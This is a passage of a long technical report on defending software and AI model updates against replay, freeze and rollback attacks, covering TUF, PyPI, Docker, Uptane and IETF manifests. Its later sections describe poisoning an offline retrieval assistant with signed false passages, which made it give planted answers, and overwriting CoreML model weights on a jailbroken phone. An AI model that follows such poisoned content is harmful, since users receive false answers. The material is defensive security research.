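| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates until the targets metadata expires, and mix targets files from different dates |
| Targets | Nothing, if the snapshot metadata lists the targets file's digest |
| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Install malicious packages |
| Root | Replace all the other keys and install malicious packages |

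A thief with the timestamp key could sign timestamp 220, set it to expire next year, and point it at snapshot 40. The laptop with the 1 June metadata would accept this until snapshot 40 expires on 19 June. A computer that has already accepted snapshot 41 would reject snapshot 40, but the thief could keep it on 41 until 8 July.

If the thief also has the snapshot key, they can sign a new snapshot 42 that lists targets 18. The laptop would miss version 1.5 until 18 August. The thief still can't add a malicious package, because the digests come from the targets metadata. They also can't make a computer that has a record of targets 19 accept targets 18.

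The conditions about digests matter because TUF lets publishers omit some digests to save space. Suppose snapshot 41 gives only the version number of the targets metadata, which is 19. A thief with the targets key could sign a second targets 19 that lists a malicious imgtool and send it in place of the real one. The signature and version number would both be correct. The specification requires the repository to ensure that a version number identifies only one file, but the repository can't control what a thief signs. A thief might also submit the false targets metadata to the repository, which would then sign a snapshot and timestamp for it if it signs them automatically.

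A thief can also raise the version numbers, which is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. If the thief signs a timestamp file with version number 1,000,000, clients that accept it will reject the publisher's lower-numbered timestamps as rollbacks. The publisher repairs this by naming a new timestamp key in the root metadata. When a client sees the change, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot metadata, so it can accept the lower version numbers again.

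A thief who steals fewer root keys than the threshold gains nothing, and the publisher can replace the stolen keys. If a thief steals enough to meet the threshold, the specification advises assuming that attackers have already installed malware on users' machines. The publisher then has to deliver new root keys outside the normal update process.

Replacing a key helps only the users who receive the new root metadata. If the publisher issues root 5 to cancel a stolen key, an attacker can withhold root 5, and clients with root 4 will keep trusting the stolen key. This can last until root 4 expires, which in the example is almost a year away. In a draft change to the specification, The Update Framework (2026) warned that root metadata usually lasts too long for its expiry to hinder attackers much. It recommended replacing the timestamp keys with every new version of the root metadata. A client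 without root 5 then couldn't verify new timestamps, and the old ones would expire within days. This doesn't help if the attacker also has the old timestamp key, because they can keep signing new timestamps with it.

### Metadata versions and software versions

TUF orders its own metadata by version but treats packages as files with names, sizes and digests, so none of its checks compares package versions such as imgtool 1.4 and imgtool 1.5. A publisher can include a software version number in an optional field, but TUF passes that field to the package manager without interpreting it.

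This allows a publisher to return to an older release deliberately. Suppose the publisher learns on 15 June that imgtool 1.5 deletes people's photographs, and decides that version 1.4 is less harmful. The publisher signs targets 20, which lists the 1.4 package again, followed by snapshot 42 and a new timestamp. All three version numbers have gone up, so the client accepts them and downloads the older software. An attacker who replays the old metadata from May offers the same package, but the client rejects it because the metadata's version numbers are lower than those it has already accepted. The IETF's sequence numbers for firmware manifests work the same way.

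The Update Framework's principles for freshness include never accepting files older than those already seen. The specification applies this rule to metadata rather than to the software's own version number, so a publisher can withdraw a faulty release and reinstate an earlier one by issuing new metadata.

A package manager with its own rule against downgrades will still keep version 1.5, even though the publisher has signed an instruction to return to 1.4. The publisher could get around this by releasing the old code as version 1.6. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a set of rules for distributing an open-source project's tools, divides the work in a similar way, leaving signatures, expiry and rollback protection to TUF and adding its own fields to the signed metadata.

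This flexibility means that if the publisher lists version 1.4 by mistake, or an employee with access to the keys lists it on purpose, every client will accept it as current. TUF can confirm that the publisher recently chose a package, but it can't check whether that was a good choice.

### What TUF does not do

TUF can't force an update if an attacker blocks it. On 11 June, the laptop whose updates are blocked reports a possible freeze attack but still runs imgtool 1.4. The software that uses TUF must then warn the user, try another mirror or stop working.

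The Update Framework can't secure a first installation unless the user already has the right root keys. These keys normally come with the client, so the user has to get the client from a trustworthy source. Someone who downloads a fake client gets the attacker's root keys, and anything the attacker signs will then pass every later check.

Even with genuine root keys, a new client has weaker protection against rollback than an established one. The rollback checks compare new metadata with stored metadata "if any", and a new client has no stored timestamp or snapshot. An attacker can therefore offer it older metadata that an established client would reject, as long as that metadata hasn't expired.

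A publisher can withdraw imgtool by signing targets metadata that no longer lists it. The framework will then report the program as unavailable to clients that request it. Installed copies keep running, because the framework does not install or remove packages. A package manager could uninstall the program when its entry disappears, but its developers would have to write that rule.

A package copied from a friend's computer never goes through these checks. According to the specification, people should verify manually downloaded files by other means. Cappos and colleagues wanted to keep the signatures on individual packages to cover this case.

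### A client that compared with zero

TUF's protection depends on the client storing the version numbers of the metadata it has seen and checking new metadata against them. A flaw disclosed in 2022 (CVE-2022-29173) broke this check in go-tuf, a Go implementation of the framework. When go-tuf updated any metadata other than the root, it ignored the stored version number and compared the new one with zero.

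A correct client that holds timestamp version 219 rejects version 217 because it is lower. The faulty client checked only that the version was higher than 0, which is always true because real version numbers start at 1. An attacker could therefore make the client install software older than versions it already knew about. Expiry dates should still have limited how far back the attacker could go, because the flaw was in the version check.

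go-tuf also saved new timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before checking the versions of the files they referred to. Metadata that failed a later check could therefore remain on the computer as if it had passed. The developers corrected both faults in version 0.3.0, and users had no other remedy than to upgrade.

Nobody would have noticed the fault in ordinary use, because an honest repository only sends higher version numbers. To find it, a tester has to give the client an old file with a valid signature and see whether the client refuses it.

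*Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) clarified in the TUF specification that a role's threshold must be at least one. Earlier text called it an integer, which would also allow zero, and a client that applied a threshold of zero literally could accept metadata with no signatures.

### The argument on oss-security

In January 2026, old signed software was discussed on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Gutmann complained that people were debating signature formats while harder problems remained unsolved, such as how to revoke the signature on a malicious program after a timestamp authority has confirmed it. Demi Marie Obenour replied, defending the debate about formats but agreeing that the harder problems lacked solutions.

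Gutmann then suggested starting from the threats. He listed two, signed malware and rollback attacks, and left the answer to each blank. Jacob Bachmeyer replied with answers to both. On rollback, Bachmeyer wrote that users should catch the attempt, and that packaging tools must warn them before installing an older version over a newer one. The signature covers the version number, so an attacker can't disguise version 1.4 as 1.6.

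Comparing a package's version with the installed one would be easy to adopt. The publisher doesn't have to run a signing service or renew anything, and the tool needs only the package and a record of what is installed. If an attacker offers imgtool 1.4 to somebody who has version 1.5, the tool displays a warning. That works for a person who reads it, but many servers install updates unattended, and there the tool would have to refuse the package.

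Like a signed version number on a model, the rule doesn't protect new users or victims of a freeze. A new computer has no copy of imgtool for version 1.4 to replace, so no warning appears. The frozen laptop already has version 1.4 and nobody tries to install anything older, so no warning appears there either, however long the freeze lasts.

openSUSE (2008) had relied on a similar rule in its reply to the mirror study. Its package manager, YaST, would not downgrade packages automatically, and openSUSE argued that an attacker between the user and the server would therefore gain nothing. But Cappos and colleagues had already allowed for such rules, and their replay attack was aimed at packages that the user was installing for the first time.

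openSUSE had a better defence in its download service, which sent all metadata from the distribution's own servers and left only the packages to mirrors. Cappos and colleagues agreed that this made attacks by mirrors much harder, though not attacks by someone who could impersonate the central service. The developers' later promise of further protection from replays and freezes suggests that they didn't regard the downgrade rule as enough.

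Bachmeyer's rule also produces the same warning for a recall as for an attacker's replay of an old package. If the publisher reinstates imgtool 1.4 because version 1.5 deletes photographs, users who downgrade as instructed will see the warning and may well ignore the next one. With TUF, the tool can check whether new, unexpired metadata lists the older package, and the warning could include the result.

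TUF does not fully protect the new computer either. On 9 June, an attacker could give it timestamp 217 and have it install imgtool 1.4, just as under Bachmeyer's rule. But under TUF this attack works only until noon on 11 June, or a little later if the computer's clock is slow. Under a rule that relies only on warnings, it would work indefinitely.

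## PyPI and Docker Hub: adopting update metadata at scale

Most Python programmers get their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository, using a package manager called pip. The Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding TUF to PyPI. Justin Cappos, who had worked on the mirror study, was a co-author. Tests in September 2013 had shown that pip was open to replay and freeze attacks and that TUF could prevent them.

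By mid-2026 PyPI still had no TUF metadata in production. Docker Hub, a large public source of container images, has offered TUF-based signing since 2015 and is shutting it down in December 2026.

### Which keys PyPI would keep online

Developers upload to PyPI at all hours and expect each release to be available immediately. Administrators can't fetch an offline key for every upload, so under PEP 458 PyPI's servers would sign each one automatically, and developers wouldn't have to do anything new.

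| Metadata | Where the keys are | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Offline, with several holders | One year |
| Targets, and the list of bins | Offline, destroyed after signing | One year |
| Individual bins, snapshot, timestamp | Online | One day |

The bins are small files that list PyPI's packages. The targets metadata and the list of bins hardly ever change, so the authors recommend destroying the keys that sign them immediately after each annual signing, so that nobody can steal them. Administrators create new keys the next year. The online roles can all share one key, because an intruder on PyPI's servers would probably get every key stored there anyway.

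This arrangement protects users from a dishonest mirror or content delivery network (a company that serves copies of PyPI's files). Because the timestamp expires after a day, a mirror could hide a new release for about that long. To withdraw a package, PyPI would remove it from its bin and re-sign the bin, which requires only the online key.

An attacker who breaks into PyPI itself can use that key to sign malicious packages. The administrators can stop this by using their offline keys to name a new key, but clients that don't receive the change could keep trusting the stolen key for up to a year.

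### Why the packages go into bins

A TUF client needs the digest of the package it is about to install. The simplest design puts all the digests in one targets file, but in August 2013 that file would have been about 42 MB for PyPI's 220,000 files. Clients would have had to download it again after almost every upload.

PyPI could instead give each project its own targets file. The snapshot lists the current version of every targets file, so it would need an entry for every project. At six bytes per version number, a snapshot covering 500,000 projects would be at least 3 MB, and an upload to any project would produce a new snapshot for everybody.

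PEP 458 avoids both problems by dividing the files among a fixed set of 16,384 bins. Suppose a developer uploads imgtool 1.5, the image viewer from the earlier example. PyPI computes a digest of the file's path and uses the first four characters to choose a bin. It then adds the file to that bin, raises the bin's version number, and signs the bin, a new snapshot and a new timestamp. A client that wants imgtool finds the bin by the same calculation and can ignore nearly all the others. The snapshot always has one entry per bin, however many packages PyPI holds.

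Let *n* be the number of files and *b* the number of bins. Each file takes 391 bytes in its bin: 128 for the digest, 256 for the path and 7 for the size. The estimate allows for two bins per installation, since the project's index page and the package itself are separate files. After a new snapshot, a returning user downloads about

2 × 391 × *n*/*b* + 6*b* bytes.

Adding bins makes each one smaller but the snapshot larger. For the 2,273,539 files PyPI had in November 2019, the formula is lowest at about 17,200 bins, which is close to the proposed number.

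| User | Metadata downloaded | Compared with an average package of 2.2 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Returning, snapshot unchanged | 109 KB | 5% |
| Returning, new snapshot | 207 KB | 9% |
| New | 1.5 MB | 69% |

New users download more because they also need the list of bins and their keys, which takes 1.3 MB. The estimates leave out the root, timestamp and top-level targets metadata, and for the snapshot they count only version numbers, not bin names. These omissions make the estimates too low, but compression would reduce the download size.

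If PyPI grew to 22 million files, the overhead for returning users would reach 50% to 54%, and the authors recommend adding bins at that point. Returning users would then have to download the longer list of bins, as new users do.

The short expiry time also means that PyPI would have to re-sign all 16,384 bins every day, even if nobody uploaded anything. The authors estimate that a server can produce at least a thousand signatures a second, so this would take about 16 seconds. A harder problem is that PyPI may publish a new snapshot while a client is still downloading the old one. PyPI would therefore put version numbers in the metadata's file names and keep old files for perhaps an hour.

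### What PEP 480 would add

*PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a second stage in which developers sign their own packages. A developer would register a public key with PyPI and keep the private key. PyPI would first list the project under the "recently-claimed" role, which uses an online key, so the release is available at once. Every few weeks an administrator would move such projects to the "claimed" role, using an offline key. After that, an intruder at PyPI couldn't forge a release of a claimed project without also stealing the developer's key.

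The intruder could still hide updates, because PyPI's servers would continue to sign the snapshot and timestamp. Developers' signatures therefore add protection against forgery but do little to prevent a freeze attack.

PEP 480, which is still a draft, predicts that developers would not use the system if they had to sign by hand and manage keys. It suggests software that derives the key from a second password and signs during the upload. Partial adoption would also leave a gap, since a program often depends on many packages. In the mailing-list discussion *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI*, one participant described a user who installs 100 files, of which developers have signed 99. An attacker who controls PyPI needs to tamper with only the remaining one. The participant saw no downside to PyPI signing with its own keys but doubted whether developers' signatures would justify the trouble.

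### PyPI's status in 2026

The Python community approved PEP 458 in 2020, but its status is still "Accepted" rather than "Final", the label for completed proposals. In June 2026, PyPA's *Getting started*, the guide for people who work on PyPI's code, still said that the TUF service was for development only and that uploads did not trigger changes to its metadata. A proposed code change called *PEP458* would have made uploads update the metadata, though only in the development environment, and would have replaced that passage in the guide. The passage was still there, so the project had evidently not adopted the change.

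On the user's side, the checks in pip depend on PyPI. In *Implement PEP-458*, jku (2020) asked pip's developers to add them, and in May 2025 the request was still open and marked as blocked.

The people doing the work blame the delay mainly on a lack of time and the difficulty of changing PyPI. According to VMware's *TUF's PyPI Integration and the Future of Software Update Security*, nobody had time for the project for years, and Python developers objected to how an early proposal would affect their work. PEP 458 was suspended in early 2019 for lack of money. A grant from Facebook then paid for work to begin, and in October 2020 the Python Software Foundation (2020) announced a live-streamed ceremony to create the first keys.

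The TUF developers' code caused further delay. VMware says TUF's reference implementation could not handle PyPI's hundreds of thousands of packages. Version 1.0.0, released in February 2022, dropped the repository tool that the draft integration depended on. Kairo de Araujo rebuilt the draft without it, according to the notes under di (2022), *Roadmap for PEP 458*. By May 2025, 38 of the roadmap's 52 tasks were marked complete.

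de Araujo, Lock and Pühringer later cut the amount of new code by half, but concluded that it would still be a drastic change for PyPI's maintainers to review and look after. They decided to build a separate service, Repository Service for TUF (RSTUF), which PyPI could notify of each upload. de Araujo (2023) reported that RubyGems, the repository for the Ruby language, had run into the same difficulty of fitting TUF into a complicated, busy platform.

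de Araujo (2025), in *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*, announced a version ready for production, with hashed bins and support for online keys. So PyPI no longer lacks suitable software, but somebody still has to connect it, run it and respond when it fails. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a website for Python programmers, described PyPI's safety team in 2026 as one person. It listed four security projects that PyPI planned to finish in 2027, and TUF was not among them.

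PyPI has meanwhile deployed a different kind of signature. Ingram (2025), in *PyPI in 2025*, reported that developers can now publish signed attestations with their packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that 40% of the PyPI packages sampled, most of which release regularly, had attestations on at least one release. Each attestation's certificate names the code repository, the automated workflow and the branch or tag from which the developer published. This is good evidence of a package's origin, but the attestation, like a model signature, stays valid on an old release.

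### Docker Content Trust

Docker added TUF in 2015 under the name Docker Content Trust. A publisher signed metadata that linked each tag, such as "latest", to an image's digest. A separate service, Notary, stored the metadata and signed the timestamps. Users who turned on Content Trust got the digest from Notary and downloaded the matching image, so someone who controlled only the image registry couldn't move "latest" back to an older image unnoticed.

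Under PEP 458, PyPI would sign everything for its developers. Docker's publishers had to create and protect keys and sign every new image, either with the `docker trust sign` command or in an automated release process. They had to run another command to withdraw a signature. Content Trust was off by default, so users had to set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1` on each machine that should check signatures.

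Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image pulls from Docker Hub used Content Trust. Users had to turn the checks on themselves, so the figure reflects the default setting as much as any opinion of TUF. It doesn't measure how many publishers signed their images.

Key management caused the most visible failure. The oldest certificates for Docker's Official Images began to expire on 8 August 2025. Docker explained that replacing certificates was impractical because its client never refreshed the ones it had stored. Downloads of these images started to fail for the few users who had Content Trust on, and Docker advised them to turn it off. That September, van Stijn wrote in *trust*, a change to Docker's command-line program, that the Notary service "now produces failures in most cases".

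TUF's current specification lets clients move from old root keys to new ones automatically, so the failure was in Docker's client, not in the idea of expiring metadata. Users still learned that a security feature had stopped their downloads and that removing it solved the problem. PEP 458 anticipated similar trouble and suggested naming pip's off switch `--unsafely-disable-package-verification` to discourage casual use.

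### The shutdown and the replacement tools

Docker (2026) said it was retiring the service because nobody maintains the original Notary code any longer, very few people use it, and other signing tools have become standard. It scheduled short outages to expose systems that still depended on Notary. Signing was to stop for four hours on both 14 and 15 July 2026, and verification for four hours on both 10 and 12 August. The full shutdown is due on 8 December 2026, but ordinary downloads will continue to work.

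Other companies are making the same change. Microsoft began phasing out Content Trust in its Azure registry on 31 March 2025 and will remove it on 31 March 2028. In *Deprecations*, Mirantis tells customers to move from Notary servers to a "client-only" arrangement.

Docker recommends two replacements: Sigstore's Cosign and the Notary Project's newer tool, Notation. Both store a signature next to the image in the registry, so nobody has to run a separate trust service. Docker can't convert the old signatures, so publishers have to sign their images again.

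Neither replacement keeps TUF's protection against old images. Suppose a publisher signs image A in January and image B in March, and points "latest" at B. With Content Trust, expiring metadata connected the tag to B. A Cosign or Notation signature covers one image, and which image the tag points to is set only in the registry. If an attacker who controls the registry moves "latest" back to A, the January signature still verifies. Publishers who use Notation can still work around this with short-lived certificates, as described earlier.

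Docker acknowledges that turning off Content Trust "removes tag-level verification" and suggests pinning images by digest. Pinning to B would prevent this attack, though users would still need to be told when to change the digest. Docker also promotes its Hardened Images, which it rebuilds whenever new vulnerabilities appear. Rebuilding helps users who receive the new images, but it also adds to the older signed images with published flaws that an attacker could replay.

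### Why Sigstore's own use of TUF was easier

Cosign uses TUF only to obtain the keys and certificates it needs to check signatures, such as those of Sigstore's certificate authority and the public key of its log. An attacker who wants users to keep trusting an old key must get past TUF's rollback and freeze checks, but those checks don't cover old images signed under valid keys.

Sigstore has very few files to list. By PEP 458's figures, ten files would need about 4 KB of targets metadata, compared with hundreds of megabytes for PyPI's two million. Sigstore therefore needs no bins, and its snapshot doesn't grow when developers sign more software. Its keys also change rarely, so people can approve each change with offline keys, which would be impossible for every upload to PyPI.

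Sigstore's operators also publish all the files themselves. They didn't have to persuade thousands of independent developers to manage TUF keys, as Docker did, or fit new code into a busy website, as PyPI's volunteers had to. Their verification software could include a TUF client and the first root keys from the beginning, and users don't have to turn it on. Sigstore's success is therefore weak evidence that a repository with millions of changing files could do the same.

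### What the critics dispute

No one who retired or delayed these systems reported an attack that got past TUF's checks. The dispute is over whether the checks add enough protection to justify the work.

A critic in the *PEP 458* discussion thread said the proposal vastly overstated its benefits. The critic argued that PyPI would sign malicious packages published in the normal way like any others, and that a break-in at PyPI itself would be harmless only if it was confined to file storage. The first point is correct, and the second is close to the proposal's own threat model, which assumes that PyPI's online keys are safe. But the proposal was mainly about mirrors and content delivery networks, where an attacker would not have the keys.

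Recent attacks help explain why PyPI's staff might put other projects first. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks on PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript repository, in which someone published malicious versions with a maintainer's stolen credentials. With PEP 458, PyPI would have signed these versions and announced them as the latest. PEP 480 could have blocked some of them, if the thief hadn't also stolen the developer's signing key. Santos-Grueiro found that refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions. This delay is compatible with freshness, because a user can have current information about every release and still wait a day before installing one. The study selected attacks that used stolen credentials, so it can't show how often attackers replay old packages.

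Defenders of signing reply that packages are also distributed outside the original repository. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points to mirrors, company proxies and files that people carry to computers with no network connection. An encrypted connection to PyPI protects files only during the initial download, but signed metadata can be passed along with them. This argument is persuasive for companies that keep internal copies, but less so for a programmer who downloads directly from PyPI.

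Defenders also think better tools will solve the complexity problem. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast and blog that interviewed de Araujo, agreed that TUF is hard to adopt but thought RSTUF made it much more approachable. PyPI's experience only partly supports this, because PyPI still hadn't put RSTUF into production ten months after its first stable release.

Low use can also have causes other than lack of interest. PyPI used to accept signatures made with GPG, an older signing program, but removed the feature because almost nobody used it. According to the announcement in the thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, users also couldn't meaningfully validate the keys behind nearly two thirds of the past year's signatures. One commenter blamed some of the low use on the administrators, who had hinted for years that they would remove GPG, partly to make room for TUF.

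Some of the burden does come from TUF's design. Docker says an advantage of the new tools is that they need no separate trust infrastructure, but Notary's regularly renewed timestamps allowed a client to notice an old image. Better software can reduce the work of running such a service, and a repository can take over signing from its publishers, but somebody still has to keep the service running and replace its keys before they expire, even in years when no one attacks it.

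## Signed updates tested on a Raspberry Pi

Some devices that run AI models are offline for weeks at a time or never connect, so they can't fetch a new timestamp file every day. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, built a question-answering assistant for such conditions and tested which bad updates it would accept. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The updates contained documents and a search index but no model weights, so the researchers didn't test updates to the language model itself.

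When a user asks a question, the assistant searches the documents for relevant passages, and the language model uses those passages to answer. An operator can therefore update the assistant's information by replacing the documents. To make the search possible, the index stores each passage's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The main test pack had 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia-based articles. As with a signed model, the publisher signed a manifest listing the digest of each file.

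The Pi took 28.8 minutes to compute the embeddings and about 4.4 milliseconds to check the signature and digests. The researchers conclude that publishers should build and sign packs on other machines, so that the device only has to check them.

Both researchers are affiliated with securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in the areas the paper covers. They report receiving no funding for the work. The experiment used open-source software, and they have released their code and data, so others can repeat it.

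### Eleven packs and two verifiers

For the update tests, the researchers added four fields to the manifest: a sequence number, an expiry time, the embedding model's name and the signing key's identifier. The Pi stored the sequence number of its installed pack. It also had a trust store with two of the publisher's keys, the current one and an older one that the publisher had revoked.

The simpler verifier checked the digests and accepted a signature by either key. The layered verifier also required a higher sequence number than the installed pack's, an expiry time in the future, a matching embedding model, and a key that the publisher hadn't revoked. The researchers gave both verifiers one valid pack, nine attacks, and one pack with a valid signature and deliberately false content.

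| Pack | Signature and digests | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected: sequence number |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected: sequence number |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected: expiry time |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected: compatibility |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected: revocation |
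| Signed with the revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected: signature |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Valid signature, false content | Accepted | Accepted |
| *Median time for the valid pack* | *4.53 ms* | *4.55 ms* |

The simpler verifier accepted six of the nine attacks, and the layered verifier accepted none. The extra checks took almost no time because they only compare a few short values.

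Each attack broke a rule that the layered verifier was designed to enforce, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis say that the tests don't demonstrate comprehensive update security. The first version of their verifier had a vulnerability that the original attacks didn't expose.

### The wrong key in the revocation check

The first layered verifier tried the signature against every key in the trust store. It then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest, but not whether that key had verified the signature. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a manifest that named the current key. The signature matched the revoked key, the verifier checked only the current key for revocation, and the pack passed.

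Let *T* be the set of keys in the trust store, *R* the revoked keys, *M* the manifest, *s* its signature and *d* the key that the manifest names. The first version accepted a pack when

Verify(*k*, *M*, *s*) = true for some *k* in *T*, and *d* is not in *R*.

The corrected version requires

Verify(*d*, *M*, *s*) = true, with *d* in *T* and not in *R*.

The researchers found the flaw during review, added the attack to their set and reran all the update tests. A pack that correctly named the revoked key would not have exposed the flaw, because the first version already rejected such packs. As with go-tuf's version check, exposing the flaw required trying a hostile case.

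Both versions can revoke keys but not individual packs. The paper describes packs as individually revocable, but the tested verifier has no list of revoked packs. A publisher who wants to withdraw one pack would therefore have to issue a replacement or revoke the entire signing key.

The pack with false content shows why a publisher might need to replace a pack it has already signed. The researchers chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly and added five misleading passages for each. Correct answers fell from 30 to none. The assistant gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave another answer once. Neither verifier could have prevented this, since the publisher's current key had signed the pack. Once the publisher discovers the problem, it can fix it by reissuing the earlier documents under a higher sequence number, but the replacement still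 has to reach the device.

### Updates that never arrive

Suppose the assistant runs on a ship with pack 7, and the publisher releases pack 8 to remove false passages. An attacker intercepts the memory stick that carries pack 8. The ship's device still has pack 7 and the same information it would have if pack 8 did not exist, so no check on the sequence number can distinguish the two situations.

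An expiry date, which TUF also relies on, would at least reveal that an update is overdue. If pack 7 expires on 1 July and nothing has arrived by then, the device can warn the crew. But the validity period must be longer than the gap between deliveries, so if a courier comes every three months, an attacker can hide a withdrawal for about three months, compared with about a day under PyPI's plan.

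The operator also has to decide whether the device should stop answering on 1 July or only give a warning. The layered verifier checks the date when it activates a pack, and the paper doesn't describe a rule for packs that expire after installation.

### Time on small devices and in cars

As with TUF, an attacker who can set the device's clock back can defeat the expiry check. The researchers assumed a correct clock and did not test this attack.

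*A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (IETF RFC 9124), by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, sets requirements for a secure clock. A clock inside the device must never run backwards, even after a power cut or a firmware update. An outside time source must authenticate the time it gives and be accurate within known limits. A clock that stops while the power is off can meet the first requirement and still fall behind.

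Many small devices can't meet these conditions, and the IETF document makes the sequence number mandatory but the expiry time optional. Publishers can use the date and time of release as the sequence number, which saves them from coordinating a counter. Devices must treat it only as a number, since a release date doesn't show what today's date is. Moran and colleagues also suggest showing the expiry date to a user, who usually knows the date, and asking for confirmation. On the ship, an honest crew member could do this without a network. The document adds that the last firmware for an abandoned product should have no expiry date, so that the device keeps working.

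The IETF has also defined the manifest's format. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires a device to check the sequence number before it carries out any of the manifest's instructions. A device with several manifests must choose the latest valid one. If that one fails, the device may fall back to the next latest, according to local policy. This keeps the device running after a bad update, but an attacker who can make the newest version fail may be able to force the device back to an older one. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved version 33 of the format as a Proposed Standard.

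Cars have the same trouble with clocks. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, in *Uptane*, a 2016 design that adapts TUF to cars, point out that the many small computers in a car usually lack reliable clocks. An attacker on the network could therefore freeze updates without stealing any key, because the car might not notice that its metadata had expired. Their solution is a time server:

1. Each computer in the car picks a random number and sends it to the server through the car's main computer.
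2. The server signs the current time together with that number and returns the result.
3. The main computer checks the replies and passes the time on.
4. When a computer next restarts, it checks the server's signature, updates its time and picks a new random number.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply, because that reply contains a different number. The attacker can still block the server's replies, so that the car's recorded time stops advancing and its metadata never appears to expire. A missing reply is a warning sign, but the car needs a rule for responding to it. The exchange also requires a two-way connection, which the offline Pi doesn't have.

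By default, Uptane also forbids the server that assigns updates from telling a car to install an older version. This limits the damage if someone breaks into that server, but it blocks a deliberate return to an earlier release. Kuppusamy and colleagues left the method for overriding the rule to a separate document.

### Protecting the stored sequence number

The layered verifier rejects old packs only because the Pi stores the number of the last pack it installed. If an attacker copies the Pi's memory card in January and restores the copy in July, the stored number returns to its January value, and the verifier again treats packs released between those dates as new. Encrypting or signing the stored number wouldn't help, because the January copy is genuine.

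*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for a different kind of state. The system trains decision trees on sensitive data, such as health records, and adds random noise so that the results don't expose any individual. Each training run uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A dishonest server operator who could restore an older saved state would also restore the used budget, and could then repeat the run many times and average out the noise.

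To prevent this, the system keeps a short record of its history in a TPM, a security chip separate from the disk. If *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous record and *x*ₙ the new training data, the next record is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by *x*ₙ),

where *H* computes a digest. The system loads its saved state and stops if the record inside doesn't match the one in the chip. It then saves the new data, writes *h*ₙ to the chip, trains the model, and saves the new state with *h*ₙ in it. A restored older state contains an older record, so the system refuses to train with it.

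A crash during training leaves the disk one step behind the chip. The system then combines the old record with the saved data, checks that the result equals *h*ₙ, and repeats only that training step with the same random numbers. The Pi would need a similar procedure. If it recorded number 8 but lost power before it finished installing pack 8, the rule against repeated numbers would make it reject the second attempt. If it installed pack 9 but lost power before recording the number, it might later accept pack 8. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis say they assumed crash safety and did not test it.

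A password protects the record in the chip. The operator can overwrite the record under a new password, but the system then fails to read it and stops. An attacker can therefore halt the system but not roll it back. The security argument for this is informal and assumes that at least one of the people supplying data is honest.

The protection took 5.0 seconds per training run on server hardware, mostly to authenticate the exchange with the chip. The Pi's 4.55 milliseconds do not include any comparable protection, so a secure sequence number could take much longer, but a few seconds would hardly matter for a monthly update.

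The chip records only states that the system itself has produced. If a new pack never arrives, the chip's record doesn't change, so this method doesn't help with withheld updates.

### Getting revocations to the device

The layered verifier also depends on an accurate trust store. An attacker who can edit it could remove the old key's revocation, or revoke the current key and block every genuine update. The researchers assumed that changes to the trust store are authenticated, but authentication doesn't ensure that those changes reach the device.

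A thief who has the publisher's key and controls deliveries to the ship could withhold the notice revoking that key, just as an attacker can withhold TUF's root metadata. The thief could also carry out a fast-forward attack by using a very high sequence number, so the Pi would need an authenticated way to reset its stored number, as TUF clients have.

Uptane helps manufacturers find devices that have missed an update. Each computer in a car signs a statement of its installed software, and the car sends these statements to the manufacturer when it checks for updates. The manufacturer can then compare them with the updates it sent. Somebody would have to carry such a report back from the offline Pi by hand.

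### Replaceable models on Apple devices

Apple's products run many small models for jobs such as sorting text messages and ranking suggestions. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files for CoreML, Apple's software for running models on its devices. Some models come with the operating system and change only when it is updated. Apple distributes others separately, as experimental variants or as downloads on demand.

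A cryptographic seal covers the operating system's files, and the device checks the seal when it starts. The researchers found no further check when an app loads a model. On a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken (removed Apple's restrictions from), they overwrote 16 bytes of a model that helps choose suggestions. The model's prediction flipped on seven of eight test inputs and became a tie on the eighth. After a restart, the original predictions returned.

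The experiment shows that someone with this much control can replace a model's weights and CoreML will run the modified model. An older version from Apple would presumably load too, but the researchers didn't try a rollback or a freeze. They also excluded attacks through Apple's delivery channels. On an unmodified phone, the seal stops even an attacker with administrator rights from changing the models that come with the operating system.

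Agyemang and colleagues recommend checking each file's digest when it loads, which would have caught all their edits. The device would also need a current list of approved digests to catch an old model. A file's age is a poor substitute for that list because an old file can still be current. For example, four of the six message-filter models on an iPhone with iOS 16.7 were identical to files still present in iOS 26.1.

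Eleven of the files are copies of three models marked as updatable, so a device can retrain them on its user's data. Retraining gives a model a new digest that Apple has not signed. A check against a fixed list would reject the retrained model, so the device would have to authenticate its own changes, as MammothDP does.

### From document packs to model weights

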